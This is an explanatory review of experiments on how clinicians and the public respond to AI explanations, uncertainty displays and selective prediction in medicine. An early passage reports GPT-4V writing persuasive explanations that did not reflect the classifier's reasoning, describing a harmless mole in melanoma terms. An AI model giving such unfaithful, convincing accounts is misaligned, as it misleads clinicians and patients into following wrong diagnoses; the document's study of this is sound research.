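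Language models can now write fluent explanations. Xu, Hu and colleagues studied their effect in two experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether the skin mark in each of 12 images was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw the prediction and confidence of an image classifier that was correct on ten of the 12. Some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation by the language model GPT-4V. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points.

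| Help from the AI | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They gave the best overall result because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate classifier, the written explanations would do worse than the bare prediction once accuracy fell below about 58%.

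GPT-4V did not make the predictions, so its explanations could also sound convincing without reflecting how the classifier reached them. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape, colour and border in terms that fitted melanoma. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

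In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in each image. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the written explanations. This is better evidence of calibrated trust than egRUE's, because it compares confidence with whether the physicians themselves were right.

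Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians, unlike the public, resisted the AI's mistakes. Expertise probably helped, but the physicians were also doing a much harder task. Their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it had little room to fall, whereas the public's started at 69.7%. Both groups did worse with a wrong prediction if they saw it before making their own judgement.

The format of a written explanation matters too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats in radiology. According to a report on the study, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning helped physicians most. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion, even though it showed that more than one diagnosis was possible.

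## What happens when clinicians see the uncertainty

Researchers at the University of Michigan built an AI system to help pharmacists check that the pills in a bottle are the ones prescribed, then tested whether pharmacists do better when they can see how uncertain the system is. Such experiments are still rare. In their 2022 review, Loftus and colleagues found that researchers had seldom used uncertainty estimates to build trust among clinicians or patients.

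The Michigan team reported decisions, trust and eye movements in separate papers. All three describe the same 30 pharmacists, so agreement among the papers doesn't count as replication.

### Thirty pharmacists and a histogram

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) report the pharmacists' decisions in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Each pharmacist judged 200 bottles online, 100 with the AI's help and 100 without. The screen showed a photograph of the filled bottle beside a reference photograph of the prescribed drug. The pharmacist had to accept the bottle if the pills matched and reject it otherwise.

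The AI was an image network that used Monte Carlo dropout and made 50 passes over each photograph. Fifteen pharmacists saw a display with four boxes, for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting it). Four green boxes meant "accept", and any mismatch meant "reject". The other 15 saw the same boxes plus a histogram of the 50 probabilities. A solid green bar meant the passes agreed, and several colours meant they disagreed.

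The network normally identifies more than 98% of photographs correctly. To give the pharmacists enough mistakes to react to, the researchers chose photographs it tended to get wrong, so its advice was right for 82 of the 100 bottles. (Lester and colleagues give its accuracy as 79%, because in three trials it misidentified the pill but still rightly advised rejection.)

Pharmacists made the correct decision 91.3% of the time without help, 93.1% with the histogram and 94.2% with the plain display. The AI helped both groups, but the group that saw the uncertainty did slightly worse overall. The reported percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of correct decisions:

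| What the AI advised | Decisions per display | Correct with the plain display | Correct with the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct drug | 900 | 893 | 847 |
| Reject a wrong drug | 330 | 303 | 317 |
| Reject a correct drug | 240 | 195 | 207 |
| Accept a wrong drug | 30 | 23 | 25 |

Lester and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the AI's advice was to accept the wrong drug. They conclude that the histogram protected against this advice, because pharmacists resisted it 83.3% of the time with the histogram and 76.7% with the plain display. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so these percentages represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. If we treat the decisions as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points in favour of the plain display to 27 in favour of the histogram. Every pharmacist also saw the same two bottles,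 and the result might have been different with others.

*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the histogram showed high certainty when the AI approved a wrong drug, so it could hardly have warned anyone about these two cases. If it did protect the pharmacists, it must have made them more careful in general.

### Caution or better judgement

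Signal detection theory offers a way to separate general caution from a better ability to tell right drugs from wrong ones. Let $H$ be the share of wrong drugs that pharmacists rejected and $F$ the share of correct drugs that they rejected. The ability to tell them apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A pharmacist who simply rejects more bottles raises both $H$ and $F$, which can leave $d'$ unchanged. Pooling the decisions gives:

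| | Wrong drugs rejected | Correct drugs rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 81.2% | 5.4% | 2.5 |
| Plain display | 90.6% | 4.6% | 3.0 |
| Histogram | 95.0% | 7.5% | 3.1 |

The AI's advice seems to have improved judgement, although the unaided trials used different bottles, which may have been harder or easier to judge. Adding the histogram barely changed $d'$ and was mainly associated with a greater willingness to reject.

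Lester and colleagues argue that more caution may still be worthwhile, since a needless second check does far less harm than giving a patient the wrong drug. In the experiment, the histogram group caught 16 more wrong drugs than the plain group but also rejected 34 more correct ones, which looks like a good tradeoff.

However, 24% of the bottles in the experiment contained the wrong drug. Suppose that 1% do in a real pharmacy and that the AI's advice is always right. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the experiment, those shown the histogram would catch about 4 more wrong drugs in 10,000 bottles, but would also make about 500 more needless rejections. Pharmacists would probably stop reacting that way after a few days of false alarms, and might then miss some of the wrong drugs that the histogram had helped them catch.

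It is also unclear why the histogram group rejected so many correct drugs. Kim and colleagues report that the histogram was a solid green bar whenever the AI correctly approved a drug. Pharmacists who saw that bar still rejected 53 of 900 correct drugs, compared with 7 in the plain group. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram reminded people that the AI could be wrong. Each display was tested with only 15 pharmacists, so a few unusually cautious ones could also account for most of the 53 rejections.

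### Lower trust, better decisions

After each bottle, the pharmacists saw whether their decision was correct, and they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues conclude that the histogram significantly increased trust at the end of the experiment ($t = -1.854$ with 28 degrees of freedom, $P = 0.04$).

That P-value comes from a one-sided test, which tests only whether the histogram raised trust. A two-sided test of the same numbers gives about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kim and colleagues state in their methods that they used a one-sided test because they had predicted the direction of the effect. In the abstract, they mention only the two-sided tests they used for other comparisons, so a reader could easily miss this.

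"End trust" was also a single rating, given after the hundredth bottle. The bottles came in a fixed order, so everyone gave this rating after the same bottle, and participants' trust changed more from one bottle to the next in the histogram group. Average trust over the whole experiment, which depends less on any one bottle, was 76.9 with the histogram and 70.3 without. This difference was not significant, even in a one-sided test.

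The changes in trust are more informative, and they were reasonable in both directions. Trust rose more in the histogram group when the AI rightly approved a drug. It also fell more in that group when the AI approved a wrong drug, perhaps because the AI had appeared so certain.

When the AI rightly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose among pharmacists who saw the plain display but fell among those who saw the histogram, even though the screen had just confirmed that the drug was wrong. The histogram was wide and multicoloured in 16 of these 22 trials. One pharmacist explained, "When the uncertainty plot had some red, it made me double check".

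A safety designer would want this double-checking. In these same trials, the histogram group rejected 317 of 330 wrong drugs, and the plain group rejected 303. Trust fell where the histogram group made better decisions, so a hospital that judged the two displays by trust alone would count the drop against the histogram.

Part of the problem may be what the histogram measured. Kim and colleagues describe it as showing the probability of the drug that the AI predicted was in the bottle. Suppose the prescription is for drug C, but some passes identify the pills as drug A and others as drug B. The histogram would be wide because the AI can't distinguish A from B. Yet every pass indicates that the drug isn't C, so the advice to reject is very reliable. A histogram of the probability that the bottle contains the *prescribed* drug would be more relevant to the pharmacist's decision.

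### Longer looks and faster answers

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also used the pharmacists' webcams to track where they looked. When the histogram was shown, pharmacists looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds both with the plain display and without help. They looked last at the histogram in 51% of the trials that included it, and at the filled bottle in 24%. They looked last at the filled bottle in 48% of trials with the plain display and 66% of trials without help.

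Tsai and colleagues interpret the longer looks as a sign that the histogram made the task more demanding, and they favour the plain display. Lester and colleagues favour the histogram, based on the same experiment. The pharmacists who looked longer could have been confused, or they could have been checking more carefully. Testing whether they also caught more mistakes might help to distinguish the two explanations.

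The histogram group also answered faster than the plain group, by an average of 0.3 to 1.9 seconds depending on the type of trial, with average response times ranging from about 5 to 9 seconds. This is odd for a display that supposedly adds mental work. The response times don't strictly contradict the eye-tracking figures, because those are medians for one part of the screen and leave out the time the eyes spent moving between places.

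Differences between the two groups of pharmacists, rather than the histogram, may explain the difference in speed. The histogram group was about 36 years old on average and the plain group about 43, and one pharmacist in the histogram group had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the plain group. The published results combine both groups' unaided trials, so they don't show whether the histogram group was faster from the start.

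### When the advice appears

In September 2026, the Michigan team published a second experiment, with 50 pharmacists, in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026). It used the same Bayesian network but did not show the histogram, so the results concern the timing of advice rather than the display of uncertainty. In one set of 100 trials, the four boxes were visible from the start. In another, the AI intervened only if the pharmacist's first answer differed from its own.

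Pharmacists' trust in the AI changed by an average of 15.4 points after it disagreed with them and by 2.6 points when it agreed and showed no advice. When the advice was visible from the start, the average change was 5.9 points. An AI that shows its advice only when it disagrees therefore draws much more attention to each of its mistakes.

Kim and colleagues say that trust fell most when the AI wrongly rejected a correct drug, but two rows of their table may have been swapped. Their design included about 800 of these false rejections in each set of trials, yet the table lists only 76 and 90. It lists about 800 observations for the rarer error, in which the AI approves a wrong drug. If the rows were swapped, it would be unclear which error reduced trust more.

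The paper reports no decisions by clinicians, so it cannot show whether it is safer for them to see the advice before or after making their own first judgement. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with opposite results. Physicians made better diagnoses when they saw the advice afterwards, whereas veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it beforehand.

### Nine physicians and an uncertainty map

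Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to hospital work in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*. They trained a network to outline infected areas on MRI scans and used Monte Carlo dropout to colour each part of the image by the network's uncertainty. On 50 patients from two other hospitals, the network misclassified 2.1% of pixels in the third of cases with the least uncertainty and 18.4% in the third with the most.

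Nine physicians then assessed the outlines for 30 of these patients, half of them with the uncertainty map and half without.

| | Outline only | Outline and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the outline, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

The gain in trust was largest among residents, at 0.9 points, and smallest among the most senior physicians, at 0.4. But each level had only three physicians, and Duan and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis to test.

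Duan and colleagues did not measure whether physicians accepted good outlines and rejected bad ones, and this can't be inferred from the average trust rating. Suppose half of the outlines are good and half are bad, and physicians without the map give all of them a trust rating of 3.2. With the map, the average would rise to 3.8 if physicians rated the good outlines 4.4 and the bad ones 3.2, but also if they rated both 3.8. The map helps physicians tell good outlines from bad in the first case, but only makes them trust everything more in the second. The study sampled equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-quality outlines, so Duan and colleagues could report trust separately for each group.

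The quality ratings offer some support for the second possibility. Physicians rated outlines shown with a map as better, although the map doesn't change the outline. Differences between the cases could explain some of this, since Duan and colleagues balanced the two groups by lesion position, lesion size and hospital, but don't mention balancing them by outline quality. Physicians may also simply have a better impression of a system that shows its uncertainty.

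Faster review is equally hard to interpret. Physicians may have gone straight to the doubtful areas and checked them properly, or they may have stopped looking at the areas that the map marked as safe. Five of the 30 outlines were obvious failures, and the map highlighted the faulty area in four of them, but Duan and colleagues do not report how many physicians noticed the faults. Neither this study nor the egRUE study with five experts compares physicians' final decisions with and without the uncertainty.

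### Two pictures of the same uncertainty

Changing only the way an AI displays its uncertainty can change how much people trust it. *Shades of Uncertainty* (Reyes, Massoumi et al., 2026) tested this with predictions of whether a patient's memory problems would progress to Alzheimer's disease within two years. The network, which was not Bayesian, turned a patient's scans and test results into a small coloured picture of the predicted diagnosis at each visit, with a strip at the edge showing its uncertainty.

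Everyone saw the uncertainty in two formats. In the binary format, the strip was either filled or empty. The continuous format also made the colours duller where the prediction was less certain. No version omitted the uncertainty, so the study can't show whether displaying it is better.

The first group consisted of 37 people, mostly graduate students, who knew more about AI than about Alzheimer's disease. They trusted the binary format more while making their decisions (7.2 out of 10, against 6.2) and felt more confident with it. One said that "the blurred transition made the prediction vague and reduced my trust". But afterwards they rated the continuous format as more reliable (6.9 against 4.9). Which format came out ahead therefore depends on when the researchers asked and whether they asked about trust or reliability.

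The second group was ten experts, including neurologists and dementia researchers. They strongly preferred the continuous format, giving it an average trustworthiness score of 8.2, against 1.8 for the other format. But on all four trust questions, the two formats' average scores sum to exactly 10 and have identical standard deviations. This would happen if each expert had divided a single scale between the two formats. An 8.2 would then show a strong preference for one format over the other, but not necessarily high trust in the AI.

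The experts judged each patient twice, once in each format, without being told that the cases repeated. Their answers changed in 23 of 66 pairs, about a third. That is a large effect for a change of colours, although some answers might have changed even if the experts had seen the same format twice. The number of pairs doesn't quite fit the design, since ten experts with six patients each should give 60.

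Reyes and colleagues conclude that the continuous format gave experts "more appropriately calibrated trust". To show this, they would need to compare trust with whether the predictions or the experts' answers were right, but they report no accuracy for either group. As one expert said, "Uncertainty is not a proof of validity". This kind of comparison should be possible, because the network's training database records the diagnosis at each visit.

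Medical students also seem to like seeing uncertainty. *The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification on Medical Students’ Perspectives* (Toh, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 131 students in Singapore and China that used cancer screening as the example. It reports that explanations and uncertainty estimates made the AI more usable, but that both need to be more relevant to clinical work. The abstract does not describe the uncertainty as Bayesian. The usability finding is a reason to keep developing these displays, but students could still follow the mistakes of a system they find easy to use.

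### Nine cases out of ten

Many people, including physicians, find probabilities hard to interpret. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested whether frequencies work better. Instead of a 90% probability, a display could show that about nine out of ten similar cases have the predicted outcome. That frequency is accurate only if the model is well calibrated.

The participants were members of the public, who judged whether 15 skin marks were cancerous. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's prediction and could then change their answer. Everyone used the same network, which was not Bayesian and was right for 12 of the 15 images. Participants saw one of four displays: the prediction alone, or the prediction with the network's raw probability, a corrected probability, or the corrected probability expressed as a frequency.

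In a study by Cao and colleagues, correcting the probability did not significantly improve how people relied on the AI. Expressing it as a frequency helped them adjust their reliance and made them less inclined to stick to their first answer regardless of the AI's answer. The researchers recorded whether people switched to the AI's answer, including when it was wrong, which is better evidence than a trust rating.

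The corrected probabilities may not have been much better than the raw ones. Cao and colleagues tried five correction methods on 50 images and chose the one that did best overall on two measures of calibration. This method reduced the expected calibration error from 0.11 to 0.06, but it was chosen and tested on the same images, which makes it look better than it is. The lack of benefit from corrected probabilities is therefore weak evidence that calibration doesn't matter to users.

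Frequencies don't always lead to better decisions either. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a frequency format helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. In another experiment they cite, stating the AI's accuracy made people rely on it more even when that accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss. People may take any number as a sign of quality without considering what it means.

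The pharmacists' histogram had a related weakness. It showed how much the 50 dropout passes agreed, but not how often the AI was right at that level of agreement. A message such as "when the passes disagree this much, the AI is wrong for three out of ten bottles" would give the error rate. The researchers would need to calculate this rate from bottles with known contents, because the spread of the passes doesn't provide it. In the chest radiograph experiment, an AI agent also used uncertainty better when it received a simple flag based on past errors instead of raw numbers.

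### Higher trust or better reliance

Only two of these experiments recorded whether people followed good advice and resisted bad advice. In the table, "Bayesian" includes dropout.

| Study | Participants | Bayesian? | Trust or similar ratings | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lester and colleagues, Kim and colleagues | 30 pharmacists | Yes | Higher at the end on a one-sided test | More wrong drugs rejected, but also more correct ones |
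| Duan and colleagues | 9 physicians | Yes | Higher with the map | Correct acceptance not measured |
| Reyes and colleagues | 37 general participants, 10 experts | No | Depended on the format and the group | Accuracy not reported |
| Cao and colleagues | Members of the public | No | Not the main measure | Reliance better adjusted with frequencies |

The pharmacist experiment is the only one that showed health professionals a Bayesian estimate and counted their correct decisions. From its results, we can calculate both parts of appropriate reliance, which are following good advice and overriding bad advice. Pharmacists followed good advice 97.2% of the time with the plain display and 94.6% with the histogram. They overrode bad advice 80.7% of the time with the plain display and 85.9% with the histogram.

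The histogram group therefore relied on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. If these rates stayed the same, the histogram would lead to more correct decisions only when the AI's advice was right less than about 67% of the time, and the real system is right far more often. A pharmacy might still prefer the histogram because it cares more about avoiding a wrong drug than avoiding a second check, but the higher trust ratings are irrelevant to that judgement.

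### Trials that measure decisions

Several newer trials focus more on clinicians' decisions. Decentrialz's *Does AI Make Clinicians More Appropriately Confident?* describes a Danish trial that was recruiting in May 2026, with a target of 125 doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology. The doctors will assess the risk of premature birth from written cases and ultrasound images. Half will see a yes-or-no prediction and half an individual risk estimate, but neither group will see an uncertainty interval around the risk. The researchers will test whether the doctors' confidence is calibrated by comparing it with the accuracy of their decisions.

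Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, lists a trial that aims to enrol 50 participants and shows one group coloured confidence signals beside a chatbot's recommendations. Reviewers who don't know which group a participant is in will check whether the participant accepted wrong information uncritically. The signals aren't Bayesian, but the trial measures an outcome missing from the tuberculosis study.

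The trial closest to the question of credible intervals (NCT07457840) comes from the University of California, San Francisco. According to the university's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 100 clinicians will each read eight invented cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They will estimate the probability of five possible diagnoses, see the AI's output and then revise their estimates. Half of the AI's predictions will be deliberately misleading.

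The trial combines two questions. One is whether it helps to display a 95% interval around the AI's probability. The other is whether the AI should give its own probability or update the clinician's. "Bayesian" in the trial's description refers to this update and not to a Bayesian neural network. The update uses a likelihood ratio, which states how much more probable the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if not:

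$$\text{updated odds} = \text{clinician's odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Tundra Space's *Integrating AI Predictions With Clinician Expertise* reproduces an example from the registry in which a clinician's estimate rises from 45% to 72%. The odds rise from 0.82 to 2.57, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.1. The same evidence would raise a colleague's estimate of 10% to only 26%. This format includes the clinician's own judgement in the answer, so a poor first estimate carries over into the updated one.

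Each clinician will see an interval in four of the eight cases, and two of those four will have misleading predictions. That would give about 200 judgements of misleading advice with an interval and 200 without. The pharmacist experiment had 270 judgements per display, but the AI had approved a wrong drug in only 30 of them. But the main analysis in the UCSF study measures accuracy over all cases. If intervals make clinicians more sceptical of good and bad predictions alike, the gains and losses could cancel out and hide a real effect. UCSF plans to examine accurate and misleading predictions separately only as a secondary analysis, and it calculated the required sample size for the main effects.

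The registry entry, last updated on 9 March 2026, lists the trial as "not yet recruiting", with completion planned for December 2026. UCSF's page also lists it as not yet accepting participants.

Even a clearly positive result would not establish that a real network's intervals help clinicians, because the researchers set the trial's intervals in advance instead of having a network calculate them. The intervals extend about 12 to 15 percentage points either side of an accurate prediction and are one and a half times as wide for a misleading one. The trial can therefore show whether clinicians benefit from intervals that reliably widen when the AI is wrong. A real network's intervals may not do this. In the pharmacist experiment, the histogram showed high certainty for both of the wrong drugs that the AI approved.

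## Using uncertainty to withhold predictions or order tests

Software can act on a prediction's uncertainty instead of showing that uncertainty to clinicians. It can withhold the prediction and leave the case to the clinician, which researchers call selective prediction, or it can suggest a test. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces selective prediction to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rule for balancing errors against withheld predictions.

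### The curve of errors against cases kept

Selective prediction needs a score $u_i$ for each patient, higher for less reliable predictions, and a threshold $\tau$. The score can come from the spread of the posterior or from plain confidence. The software shows a prediction if $u_i \le \tau$ and hides it otherwise. Two numbers describe the result, which *GLiDE* (2026) defines for a confidence score and which look like this for an uncertainty score:

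$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[u_i \le \tau], \qquad \text{error rate}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[u_i \le \tau]\; e_i}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[u_i \le \tau]}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of predictions shown, and the error rate is the share of those that are wrong. Varying the threshold gives a curve of error rate against coverage.

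In the earlier ten-patient example, the network was wrong about three patients. Its spread was large for two of them and for one patient it got right. Showing all ten predictions gives an error rate of 30%. Hiding the three with a large spread leaves one error among seven, or 14%, but the clinician must then judge those three patients alone. If the clinician makes the same two mistakes as the network, the hospital still misjudges three of the ten patients.

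Published curves have the same problem. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* simulates sending the most uncertain images to a dermatologist and reports the accuracy on the rest. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Share referred | Model's accuracy on the images kept | Model's accuracy on the images referred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | |
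| 10% | 95.1% | 68% |
| 20% | 98.2% | 69% |

Out of 1,000 images, the model gets 76 wrong. Referring 200 images to a dermatologist leaves 14 errors among the 800 that the model keeps, and the dermatologist receives the other 62. For the whole system to be 98.2% accurate, the dermatologist would have to be right about 98.2% of the referred images, which are the hardest fifth. A dermatologist who got 80% of them right would bring overall accuracy to 94.6%, and one who got 69% right would leave it at the model's own 92.4%. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about business software, makes the general point that a deferral rate does not measure what happens to the deferred cases.

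The error score that Jebeli and colleagues used for retinal photographs is the average height of this curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this average gives too much weight to mistakes the model is very confident about. Suppose one prediction in ten is wrong. If it is the most confident prediction, the error rates along the curve are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/10, with an average of 0.29. If it is the second most confident, the average is 0.19. The paper's alternative divides the number of errors among the predictions shown by the total number of patients, which gives averages of 0.10 and 0.09. This is a fairer summary of the errors in the predictions shown, but it still leaves out any mistakes clinicians make when the prediction is withheld.

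A low error rate also may not show which patients the errors affect. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) as finding that withholding predictions can harm patients with under-represented conditions when calibration varies between conditions, even if the overall calibration error looks small.

For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease. The network classifies eight of them as healthy with high confidence and makes low-confidence predictions for the other 12. Withholding the 100 least confident predictions, which include those 12, leaves 900. If the network classifies every remaining healthy patient correctly, its error rate is 8 in 900, or 0.9%. But it misses the disease in all eight remaining patients who have it, and clinicians would see no warning to check them again.

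### When the spread should change a decision

Whether to refer a patient depends on what the referral could change. Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 10, treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1, and correct decisions have no loss. For a patient with disease risk $p$, the expected loss is $10p$ without treatment and $1-p$ with it, so treating has the lower expected loss when $p$ is above 1/11, or about 0.091.

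Two new hypothetical patients, C and D, both have an average predicted risk of 0.09. Every sampled network gives Patient C a risk of 0.09, while half of the networks give Patient D a risk of 0.01 and the other half 0.17.

| | Cost of not treating | Cost of treating | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient C | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Patient D, deciding now | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Patient D, if the risk is really 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
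| Patient D, if the risk is really 0.17 | 1.70 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

If the clinician has to decide now, only the average matters, as it did for Patients A and B, and the expected cost is 0.90 for both patients. But if the clinician could first learn Patient D's true risk, the expected cost would fall to the average of 0.10 and 0.83, which is 0.465. That saves 0.435. For Patient C there is nothing more to learn about the risk, so the saving is zero. Decision theorists call this saving the value of information:

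$$\text{value} = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[C(a,p)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\min_a C(a,p)\big],$$

where $a$ is the choice to treat or not, $C(a,p)$ is its expected cost at risk $p$, and the averages run over the posterior. A specialist's review that revealed the true risk would be worth paying for if it cost less than 0.435, but only for Patient D.

The size of the epistemic uncertainty is a poor guide to this value, because learning the true risk helps only when the possible risks fall on both sides of the treatment threshold, which is 0.091 here. Patient B, whose networks gave risks of 0.1 and 0.9, has 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while Patient D has only 0.067. Software that referred the patients with the most epistemic uncertainty would therefore choose Patient B before Patient D. But both of Patient B's possible risks are above the threshold, so the clinician should treat either way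 and learning the true risk would have no value.

Whether to order a test also depends on what the clinician would learn from it. Suppose a blood test detects the disease itself, and is right for 90% of people who have it and 90% of people who don't. Treating only those who test positive would have an expected loss of 0.09 from missed disease and 0.091 from needless treatment, or about 0.18 in total. That is a large reduction, but it is the same for Patients C and D, because the test gives information about whether the patient is ill and both have a 0.09 chance of being ill. The posterior's spread is therefore no reason to order this test for one patient and not the other.

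The spread matters when the next step could show which group of networks is right. A specialist who has seen many patients like Patient D might be able to tell. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which studies medical language models, separates asking for more information about the patient from handing the case to a clinician. A single threshold on an uncertainty score doesn't distinguish between these actions, although one may help where the other doesn't.

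All of this assumes that the spread is right. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compared three approximate Bayesian methods for predicting death from prostate cancer. All three had an AUROC of 0.86 and were well calibrated on patients like those in training, but their epistemic uncertainty differed markedly. The same patient could look like Patient C under one method and Patient D under another.

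### How clinicians respond to a hidden prediction

Most evaluations of selective prediction are simulations. They combine the model's answers on cases where it makes a prediction with answers from clinicians working without AI on the rest. This assumes that a clinician who knows the AI has withheld a prediction behaves like one who has no AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians. They wrote 45 cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. Each clinician judged nine cases online, estimating how likely each cause was and choosing treatments.

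Clinicians saw the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a prediction for every condition, while the remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. Before starting, those 134 had to confirm that the message could replace either a positive or a negative prediction.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses, not an uncertainty score, to choose which predictions to hide. They hid 28 of the 135 predictions. Those 28 were right only 10% of the time on average, while the other 107, which were always shown, were right 91% of the time. A real uncertainty score would be much worse at finding errors, so the experiment tests how people respond when predictions are withheld accurately, not whether a Bayesian network could withhold them that accurately.

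The table covers the conditions whose predictions Jabbour and colleagues had marked for hiding.

| | No AI | Inaccurate predictions shown | Inaccurate predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI, and treatment accuracy part of the way back. It also removed the extra needless treatments. But clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the bad predictions, and 35% more than with no AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

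How bad this is depends on how harmful each type of error is. With the weights from the earlier example, 10 for a missed treatment and 1 for a needless one, the total harm for 100 patients who need a treatment and 100 who don't is 350 without AI, 465 with the inaccurate predictions shown and 461 with them hidden. By this measure, hiding the predictions removed almost none of the added harm. The ten-to-one ratio is only an illustration, but Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this condition.

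The results are better across all the predictions, because clinicians also gained from the accurate ones they saw. On those 107, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group with selective prediction. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives overall accuracies of roughly 73%, 75% and 77%. Selective prediction is the best of the three if all errors count the same.

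Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this, or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally.

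Tiredness or haste could also explain some of the rise from 31% to 42%, because the three cases without AI always came first. Neither would affect the comparison between the two randomised groups, who missed 41% and 42%. So at a minimum, replacing a wrong prediction with a message did not help clinicians find the patients who needed treatment.

### Hiding predictions from simulated clinicians

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studied the same strategy with far more patients but without asking any clinicians to use it. It used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care. Another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days.

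A second model, called an auditor, then selected which predictions to hide. One version selected those likely to be wrong, and another selected those with high uncertainty. The predictive models were collections of decision trees. The uncertainty came from comparing parts of a single collection, and no Bayesian neural network was involved.

The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but a program simulated their responses to the AI. It always accepted a prediction for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted 20% of predictions for everyone else. It changed a decision only when the model rated the patient's condition as more serious than the clinician had. The table gives the AUROC of the resulting decisions.

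| | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Hidden if likely wrong | Hidden if uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.775 | 0.773 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806 | 0.807 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.909 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.916 |

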